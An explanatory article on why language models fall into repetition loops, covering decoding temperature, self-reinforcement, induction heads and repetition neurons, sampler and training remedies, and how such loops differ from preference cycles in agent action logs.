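# Repetition loops in language models and cycles of preference: how to tell them apart

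## What are the two kinds of loop?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. In a repetition loop, a well-known fault, the model writes the same passage again and again because the copies already in front of it make another copy more likely. Decision theorists study a different kind of loop, the cycle of preference. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C can keep swapping one for the next and never settle. The two mechanisms have little in common, but they may be hard to tell apart from only a log of what happened.

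### Two records

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a repetition loop. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 750 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on Wikipedia articles, then gave it a few lines about a crater on the Moon to continue. The model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, followed by "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." It then repeated that second sentence word for word until the end of the printed excerpt. People almost never repeat whole sentences back to back (Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02% in the Wikipedia text), so the model can hardly have learned to do this by imitating its training articles.

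The other record comes from an invented example, in which a software agent that books travel can change a hotel reservation any number of times. It starts with a room at hotel A, then switches to B, which is closer to the station, then to C, which is quieter than B, then back to A, which is cheaper than C. Each time, it prefers the new room to the one it gives up. If nobody stops it, it repeats the cycle, and the log reads A, B, C, A, B, C. If each hotel were replaced with a sentence, the log could just as well come from a model stuck on a three-sentence passage.

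### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its context is everything it reads before producing the next token, including its own output so far. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

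The model itself does no more than that. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point firmly: the output is a whole probability distribution, and choosing one word from it is a separate decision problem. The simplest rule for choosing is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature then controls how random the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

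$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
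| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With greedy decoding, the model looks up the order every time. With random sampling at temperature 1.0, it does so in about 64 out of 100 runs, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling behaves more and more like greedy decoding. All three columns use the same scores.

The software adds each new token to the end of the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This makes repetition loops possible. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model that has written "The main reason is" twice. The repeated phrase is now part of the context, which may favour a third copy, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the paragraph is making progress. Xu and colleagues measured this tendency to repeat and found that it grows with nearly every copy.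 Under greedy decoding the model cannot leave the loop, whereas a random draw will sometimes pick a different word and break it.

The crater model is small and old, but newer models loop too. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* warns that a temperature below the default of 1.0 may lead to looping, particularly on hard mathematical tasks. Google has removed the setting from some later models. Its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the setting from their requests, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that model ignores any custom value. This may well spare users some loops, but it also means that an outsider who sees one of these models loop can't raise the temperature to see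 whether the loop stops.

### From text to action

An agent here is a language model plus a harness, the software that runs the model's actions and writes the results into its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a context containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of calls.

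Two details of this design matter for loops. First, an action begins as text, which the harness parses and carries out. Second, each new context begins with the old one unchanged, so it includes the agent's past actions word for word. They stay there until the text nears the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, when Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version.

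A fault in text generation can cause an agent to repeat an action. If something makes a string of tokens likely to recur, and the string is a command, the harness will run the command each time the model writes it. This can happen with failed actions too, since almost every harness copies the failed call verbatim into the context next to the error message, as Gumaan (2026) observes in *Feedback That Backfires*. A repetition loop that would only produce tedious text in a chat window could make an agent with a payment tool repeat the same purchase many times.

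*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the search and got a pair of coordinates, then ran the same search again without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates. Then it searched a third time. The log doesn't show whether the earlier searches in the context made another copy more likely, whether the agent in some sense judged a further search to be the best move, or whether it had lost track.

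### What a repeating record leaves open

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, supply an exact definition of a repeating sequence. Write $w_t$ for the token at position $t$. The sequence repeats with cycle length $n$ if there is some point $T$ (a position now, no longer the temperature) such that

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

The tokens before $T$ can be anything. From $T$ on, every token equals the one $n$ places later. The crater model used whole words as tokens, and its sentence has thirteen words and a full stop, which also counts as a token, so $n$ is 14. The hotel log also fits this description if we replace tokens with moves and set $n$ to 3.

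The definition describes only the output, but Mahaut and Franzon show that even in plain text, the same loop can come from two different internal processes, neither involving preferences. They collected ordinary sentence openings that sent a model into a cycle under greedy decoding. Then they built a second set of prompts that presented the cycling passage twice and left the model to continue the pattern. Both kinds of prompt led to the same repeated text. The model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the start in the first case, while in the second the probability started low and rose as the copies accumulated.

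Periodic output does not by itself require a special cause. Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* that greedy decoding with a bounded context must end in a cycle if it runs long enough with no outside input. A bounded context can take only finitely many values, so one must eventually recur. Because greedy decoding is deterministic, the same output then follows as before, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

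Pakniyat calls repetitive looping a direct consequence of this theorem, which seems too strong. GPT-2-small, the paper's running example, has about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts, and the theorem allows the model to go through nearly all of them before repeating any. It therefore can't explain why the crater model got stuck after two sentences in a 14-token cycle. Explaining that requires an account of why repetition makes further repetition more likely. The theorem also stops applying once a harness feeds in results from outside. It does show that a finite deterministic system will end in a cycle whether or not it has preferences, so a cycle alone isn't evidence of circular preferences.

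### Preference cycles and action loops

A preference cycle is a set of strict preferences that runs in a circle, such as B over A, C over B and A over C. No ranking can satisfy all three. A trader can charge an agent with these preferences a small fee to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, which leaves the agent with A again and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

This definition concerns what an agent would choose between given options, and a log is only indirect evidence of that. Hotel A may have cut its price while the travel agent was at C, in which case going back was sensible and there is no cycle. The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Xu and colleagues write that language models "have a preference to repeat the previous sentence", but they measured a rise in probability. Using the word "preference" doesn't settle whether a high probability of writing something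 ever amounts to preferring it.

An *action loop* is an agent's repetition of one action or a series of actions, whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues use a narrower definition that a program can check. They count a step as looping if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. This sensibly excludes an agent that keeps checking a download and sees the percentage rise, but it would also exclude many money pumps. If the travel agent pays a fee at each move and the booking tool reports the remaining balance, every result is different, so the detector would find no loop even though the agent keeps losing money.

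Action loops are common by that narrower test. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, the Qwen3-8B agent looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps to save space. Chen and colleagues also found loops in agents built on Llama and Gemini models.

Some of these loops look like neither repetition loops nor preference cycles. To see why summaries made things worse, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in the middle of tasks and prepared two versions of the agent's history at each, one with the record of the latest completed call and its result and one without it. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Copying is a poor explanation for the increase, because the text to copy had been removed. Circular preferences aren't needed to explain it either, since an agent with no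 record of a call has good reason to make it. But forgetting can't explain all the repetition, because in about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

Other causes are more mundane. Sebastian Raschka lists programming mistakes that produce loops, such as code that feeds the model its original prompt without the latest token, so that it keeps answering the same question. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models that rewrote a sentence for fifty rounds, each time seeing only the latest version. Under greedy decoding, the chain soon settled on one sentence or a short alternation between near-paraphrases. Earlier copies could not accumulate in the input, and the alternation is consistent with a deterministic rule that happens to lead from one sentence to another and back.

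Sorting action loops by cause, into repetition loops, preference cycles and other kinds, is useful in practice because a bug and a lost record need different fixes. It also matters to an older dispute about coherence arguments, which hold that an agent must have consistent preferences, or act as an expected-utility maximizer, to avoid sure losses. Some people conclude from these arguments that capable AI agents will become like this. An agent caught in an action loop loses at least time and computing power, but what keeps the loop going determines whether this is the kind of loss the arguments are about.

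## Why does repeating a phrase make it more likely to be repeated again?

Text degeneration is the collapse of generated text into dull or endlessly repeated passages. It has puzzled researchers since at least 2019, because the models that got stuck were otherwise good at predicting text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the opening paragraphs of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

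| Source of the text | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.0 | 0.22% |

Like greedy decoding, beam search looks for highly probable text, but it keeps several candidate continuations at once. Both methods produced loops far more often than people do. Plain sampling produced loops about as rarely as people do, but its text often became nonsensical.

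Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave repetitive text a much higher probability than human text, which ruled out the possibility that the search methods had missed some better and more probable text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and greedy text only 1.50. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which would keep human writing away from the most predictable words.

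Part of the gap has a simpler cause, which is that once a loop is under way, each of its tokens is nearly certain, and this lowers the average. Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever the length. They charted this feedback but did not analyse it further.

### Measuring the effect

Xu and colleagues systematically measured how much an earlier copy of a sentence raises the probability of a word when the sentence is repeated. In the text "I love oranges. I love oranges.", both occurrences of "oranges" follow "I love", but the second also has an earlier copy of the sentence in its context.

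They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. They pasted 100 copies of each in a row, fed the result to their model and read off the probability of every token. Because the researchers supplied all the copies, the results don't depend on which sentences the model happens to get stuck on by itself. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, let $x_{n,l}$ be token $l$ of the sentence when it already has $n$ copies before it. The first measure is the average token probability,

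$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all the text before it})$$

The second is the share of tokens with a higher probability than in the first occurrence of the sentence. The third, the winner rate, is the share that have both risen in probability and become the model's top choice. The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding.

With a single earlier copy, over 90% of tokens became more probable in all three kinds of text. That count includes rises of any size, so it doesn't by itself show that the model was close to looping. But as copies accumulated, all three measures kept rising almost without interruption until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, and the measures rose faster and higher for real sentences than for random strings. This helps explain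 why greedy decoding, which writes probable sentences, is so prone to loops.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in much larger models. Repeating "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten copies of a sentence greatly raised its probability in every model tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even for strings of random words, the probability rose from near 0 to near 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that the earlier work found a weaker effect for random strings because it used a smaller model with less training data.

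The random strings make it hard to describe a repetition loop as a preference. A meaningless string is no better than the alternatives, and it becomes probable only because someone pasted it into the context. If we said the model preferred repetition itself, that "preference" would apply to any string, and would shift to a different one as soon as the context changed.

Repetition can make a token more likely even when the copies aren't exact. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random words in each copy. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 when it came directly after the first, and to about 0.2 when other words stood between them. The effect was stronger in larger models.

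### From one more copy to a hundred

How long a loop lasts is a matter of arithmetic, which Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, work out exactly. As long as the loop continues, its next token is known in advance, and so is the context at every step. The probability $Q$ of one more complete copy is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of $m$ more copies is the product of $m$ such values. If $Q$ stays constant, the expected number of further copies is

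$$\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

For a sentence of ten tokens, all equally probable, this gives:

| Probability of each token | Probability of another copy | Expected further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 |

The expected number of repeats rises most steeply when token probabilities are close to 1. For a ten-token phrase, raising each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about half a copy, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about ninety. The self-reinforcement effect causes loops by pushing probabilities into this upper range.

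The table also understates the problem because it holds $Q$ fixed, while each new copy tends to raise it. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the typical chance of leaving the loop during the next copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. If $Q$ levels off below 1, sampling must eventually leave the loop, although it may well reach the user's token limit first. Chen and Wang prove that if the chance of escape instead shrinks fast enough with each copy, the loop has some probability of never ending.

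Greedy decoding can keep repeating a sentence even when its token probabilities are far below 0.99. If every token of the sentence has a probability of 0.6, sampling will complete another copy only 0.6% of the time, but greedy decoding will complete it every time, because no other token can have a probability above 0.4.

Most software samples in a way that falls between these two extremes. It discards improbable tokens, to avoid the nonsense that plain sampling produces, and then draws from the rest. The best-known method is nucleus or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as a remedy for degeneration. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.9. But if the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.92, it meets the threshold alone and becomes the only candidate, which removes the 8% chance of choosing a different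 token. Chen and Wang call this a lock. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their passages locked, depending on the model, while none did under plain sampling.

Locks may matter less in practice than this suggests. With truncation off and the temperature at 0.6, nothing can lock, yet 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B still looped until they hit the 3,000-token limit. With the developer's recommended settings, which use the same temperature but do discard tokens, 59 outputs looped. At temperature 1.0 without truncation, 24 did. For this model, the low temperature seems to have caused most of the loops.

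### Entering a loop and staying in it

The arithmetic so far begins with a loop already running. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it, which they call persistence. If $R$ is the probability of entering a loop at some point, $\rho$ the highest probability of staying in it at any step, and $\ell$ the number of steps it takes for the repetition to dominate the text, then

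$$P(\text{repetition dominates the text}) \le R\,\rho^{\ell}$$

Halving the risk of entry halves this upper limit. A small reduction in persistence can lower it more, because the effect compounds with each step. Over 100 steps, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces $\rho^{\ell}$ from 0.37 to 0.13.

To test how easily a loop can be prevented at its start, they generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found the point where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The greedy result is stronger evidence that the new tokens made the difference, because greedy decoding would otherwise have produced the same text, while sampling again might have avoided many of the loops without them. Still, some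 contexts make loops hard to prevent, since about four in ten of the greedy loops survived the change or gave way to new ones. The method can't be used while text is being generated, because finding the start of a loop requires seeing what comes after it.

The distinction also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Larger models reinforce repeated text more strongly, according to Yan and colleagues, yet they seem to loop less. On the same prompts, Chen and Wang found loops in 15.6% of outputs from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and in 4.5% of outputs from one with 35 billion. Both findings can hold if larger models enter loops less often, though Chen and Wang did not measure persistence in the 35-billion-parameter model.

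### How common loops still are

How often models loop depends heavily on the task. Chen and Wang asked five open models for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON (a data format), using ordinary settings, and between 1% and 34% of the results contained a loop. Loops were rarer in prose, with none from Qwen3-4B and a rate of 7% from Llama-3.1-8B. Structured text repeats its format by design, which presumably makes models more likely to repeat the content too.

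Results for long prose are more reassuring. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, asked nine open models for pieces of at least 2,000 words and let them stop on their own. At temperature 1.0, between 90% and 93% of the pieces neither ended in a loop nor had any section that an automated judge marked as incoherent. However, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found verbatim looping even in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, though they ran these models in compressed form, which tends to make repetition worse.

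Speech models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Full-duplex models listen and talk at the same time, producing a token for every short frame of audio, even while the other person is speaking. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, 2026) played 40 recorded conversations to such models for up to an hour each. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of its runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. In one conversation, a model began by introducing itself sensibly, but six minutes in, it was saying "you go back to your normal life" over and over.

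To test for self-reinforcement, Kim and colleagues inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, in conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. They found a second cause in how memory is handled. Both models keep only about the last four minutes in memory, and preserving the first entry in that memory raised the share of Moshi's runs without repetition from 35% to 90%. Losing this entry apparently helps to start loops, which the model's own recent words then reinforce.

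### What the remedies change, and what they cost

Some remedies retrain the model. The usual training objective rewards a model only for giving the correct next token a high probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed this objective for degeneration and added a penalty for giving a high probability to tokens that have already appeared. For each such token $c$, except where it is the correct next token, the penalty is

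$$-\log(1 - p(c))$$

The penalty is about 0.1 when $p(c)$ is 0.1 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. A second version applies the penalty to repeated phrases in text that the model itself has generated. The weakness of the first version is that lowering the probability of some tokens raises the probability of others, and *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that these may be irrelevant.

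Xu and colleagues aimed at the self-reinforcement effect itself. Their method, DITTO, trains the model on sentences pasted many times in a row and penalizes it unless each token's probability is a set fraction of what it was in the previous copy. With the fraction at one half, each copy should make the next one less likely. They compared the methods under greedy decoding, and used a score called MAUVE, from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the output resembles human text:

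| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on real text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens | 28.3% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and phrases | 7.6% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | | |

The fuller version of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its output usually had little to do with the prompt. Token-level unlikelihood training also left the self-reinforcement effect in place, whereas DITTO reversed it, so that probabilities fell as copies accumulated. DITTO also improved perplexity here, but that improvement may not carry over to other models. When Lee and colleagues tried DITTO on a Llama model whose width they had cut by a quarter, the share of repetitive texts fell from 7.3% to 5.3% and perplexity got slightly worse. Their own two methods together lowered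 the share to 0.6% but worsened perplexity somewhat more.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that earlier remedies of this kind all work because they penalize repetition in the training data. If so, they risk penalizing useful repetition too. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of good and repetitive answers. Faulty outputs fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. Adding a stage of fine-tuning before this training brought accuracy back up to 92.7%.

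Other remedies change how the software picks tokens without changing the model. Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to escape a loop, but also more likely to produce tokens that make no sense. Roush and colleagues ran coding agents with top-p sampling at temperature 2.0, and the agents fixed none of 100 software bugs because their commands turned into garbled text.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, which is crude because most text has to reuse words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that, under a strong penalty, could no longer write valid code and changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". In speech models, penalizing recent words makes silence relatively more probable, and Kim and colleagues had to correct for this. Their combined fix cut repetition in PersonaPlex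 from 90% of runs to 2.5%, but the model still fell silent for at least two minutes in nearly half of the runs.

Self-reinforcement can also outgrow a fixed penalty. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 locks in a token once its probability reaches 0.9, because no other token can then be sampled. Subtracting 3 from the token's score raises the probability it needs before the penalty to 0.9945, but after enough copies the typical token in a loop exceeds that too. A penalty that grows with every use of a word will eventually break any lock, but it also penalizes ordinary words in long texts. When Chen and Wang tried one on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requested items the model produced fell from 66% to 43%.

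The DRY sampler (short for "don't repeat yourself") is more selective. It checks whether the end of the context matches an earlier passage, and penalizes only the token that would extend the match. After a second "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the", it would penalize "northern" and leave other words alone. If the match is $n$ tokens long, the usual settings subtract

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

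from the token's score, for any match of two tokens or more. A match of three tokens cuts the odds of the next one to about a quarter, and a match of ten makes it practically impossible. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY reduced the rate at which models extended earlier passages by 47%. Random changes to the scores, applied equally often, made no clear difference. Blocking all repeated sequences outright reduced repetition further but cost a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more than ten percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics, where DRY cost nothing measurable.

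Chen and Wang disagree with Weidmann and colleagues about how much DRY hurts accuracy. With DRY, Qwen3-4B fell from 83.0% to 68.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, since derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. In one case the model correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its final answer. Chen and Wang used smaller models and harder problems than Weidmann and colleagues, and set DRY to check more of the preceding text for matches. Shortening that range recovered only about a third of the loss, so model size and difficulty probably account for much of the rest.

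DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which caps the penalty in text with many of them. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in Chen and Wang's tests had at most seven tokens between these stopping points. Chen and Wang propose penalizing a continuation according to how often it has already occurred. Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with this one left only one of 1,800 structured outputs looping to the limit, and mathematical accuracy returned to normal.

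Both versions still interfere when a user wants repetition. When asked to repeat a text word for word, two models completed over 90% of tasks with ordinary settings but only about 10% with DRY. In a related test that required the same note in every record of a table, the models kept writing the note but added spaces to the later copies, so the copies no longer matched.

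## What in the network and its training does the copying?

DRY and other samplers adjust scores that the model has already computed, so they leave the tendency to copy in place. Several research groups have looked for the source of this tendency inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward neurons, which work on each position separately. Both contribute to repetition loops. The best understood part is a type of attention head called the induction head.

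### How an induction head copies

Suppose the context reads A B C A B, where each letter is a token. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a head adds to each token a record of the token just before it. The C in third place now carries the information that it followed a B.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second B, with these records. The match leads it to C.
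3. The induction head raises the score of C as the next token.

In effect, the pair finds the previous B and retrieves the token that followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because C's position contains no information about the B before it until the earlier head has acted.

If the model now writes C, the context becomes A B C A B C. A followed the earlier C, so the induction head raises the probability of A, then B, then C again. This happens whatever the letters stand for, which fits the finding that models also reinforce strings of random words.

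In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define these heads by how they behave on a repeated random sequence. During the repeat, the heads attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and they raise that token's score. The researchers found that such heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. The models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text during the same short period.

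A rough calculation suggests how copies could reinforce one another. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens in the context. Suppose that a matching token gets 50 times as much as any other, that the repeated phrase has ten different tokens, and that 200 other tokens came before it. With $m$ copies in the context, the matching tokens together get a share of about

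$$\frac{50m}{50m + 9m + 200}$$

This gives 19% for one copy, 31% for two and 72% for twenty, and levels off near 85%. The numbers are invented and real heads are less regular, but the curve resembles the one Xu and colleagues measured. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related hypothesis, "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the output scores and leave the other heads little influence.

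### Why copying is hard to remove

Language models need to copy to predict text well. Once an article has introduced a Dr Okonkwo, the next "Dr" will probably precede the same surname, however rare it is in the training text. Similarly, when an article starts to repeat a quotation, the same words will probably follow. Copying also helps with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

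To find out which repetitions a model relies on, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text. About half were grammatical, such as repeated articles and conjunctions. A quarter were stock expressions like "pair of", and the remaining quarter were specific to the topic of the text. When they hid the earlier occurrences from a GPT-2 model, the probability of the topic words dropped noticeably, while that of the other words hardly changed. The model could predict "pair of" from general patterns of English, but it needed the context to predict words specific to an article about generals' uniforms.

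Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B performs when induction heads are disabled. They gave the model ten labelled strings, some with a pattern (such as XHXH) and some without (such as ZEWF), and asked it to label another. Disabling 31 of its 1,024 heads cut the share of patterned strings it labelled correctly by at least about 75 percentage points on three letter tasks, and by 53 and 63 points on two word tasks. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of these heads hurt performance about as much as disabling them.

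These are pattern-matching tasks, where induction heads should matter most. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but mainly correlations for large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task rather than a token to copy. Even so, induction heads remain a standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses them as a case study in three chapters.

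### Neurons and features that sustain loops

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for feed-forward neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared average activity over the 30 tokens before the second copy began with average activity over the next 30. Only a few neurons stood out. Most often these were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network.

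To test whether these neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons to zero from the point where each loop started. This cut the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Disabling random neurons had a smaller effect. They estimate that about 70% of the problem has some other cause.

They also did the reverse, boosting the neurons in texts that had not looped. When they did this while Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains, it finished its sentence and then started copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying in general rather than particular words. However, boosting random neurons also produced many loops, so almost any disturbance may make a network liable to repeat itself.

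Doan and colleagues think that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which reinforce it. Disabling both reduced the recognition of patterned strings by more than 90% on three of the five tasks, a greater loss than from disabling either alone. This supports their account less than it seems to, because if the two worked strictly in sequence, disabling either should cause nearly all of the loss. The larger combined loss may mean that they work partly in parallel. Hiraoka and Inui also found that, in two of the three models they compared, the layers with the most repetition neurons did not closely match those with the most induction heads.

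Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the network reduced looping by up to 40% but lowered scores on the patterned strings by 38 to 68 points. Disabling the same number in the middle layers also reduced looping, and lowered scores by at most 7 points. The middle layers are therefore a better target for reducing loops without losing in-context learning.

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that separates a layer's activity into many features, each ideally with one meaning. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one feature at a time and labelled it a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a scale of word reuse.

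In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying all the repetition features raised the repetition score on questions that ask for lists from 0.25 to 0.66, while amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.27. But Yao and colleagues had picked the repetition features for having this effect, so some of the difference was to be expected. Turning the features off, which is a better test, lowered the score on the list questions to 0.18 but barely changed it on simple factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove. The features that turned up repeatedly related to names, times and mathematics. Some of them may just supply subject matter, which the model then overuses.

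In some networks, repetition may not depend on a few specialised parts. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate protein sequences. In both models, the activity of many neurons was weakly associated with repetition, and no single neuron had a strong association.

### Editing loops out of a model

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues tried to remove loops permanently by changing a small number of weights. They worked with Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that tends to loop on long factual lists. When they asked the smallest model, E2B, to list the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times in a row, still numbering each entry.

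They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the probability of the looping token, then tried edits to the most promising ones and checked whole outputs for loops. In the 26B model they switched off experts instead, which are sub-networks that the model uses for only some tokens. After choosing the edits, they tested them with new random seeds on six prompts they had not used before, for 96 outputs per model:

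| Gemma 4 model | Parts edited | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The edits caused no detectable loss of ability on general benchmarks. The result for E4B is the most convincing because the chosen edit beat five random edits of the same size, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. For 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. All the loops occurred on four prompts that paraphrased those used to choose the edits, so the edits may not work as well on other tasks.

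Reversing the effect of the single neuron in the title removed all 13 loops from the 128 E2B outputs used to select it. On 96 new outputs, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4, and three of those four appeared only after the reversal. The two-neuron version worked better but made the lists less complete, reducing coverage from 79.5% to 69.5%.

These neurons are probably not the source of the loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons again using other loops from the same prompt, the top 100 overlapped by only about 10% on average in E4B and 20% in 31B. Suppressing the copying stopped the larger models from repeating a phrase word for word, but when allowed to write for longer, they began to correct themselves repeatedly over facts they still could not recall, such as the title of a television episode.

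### Two processes behind the same text

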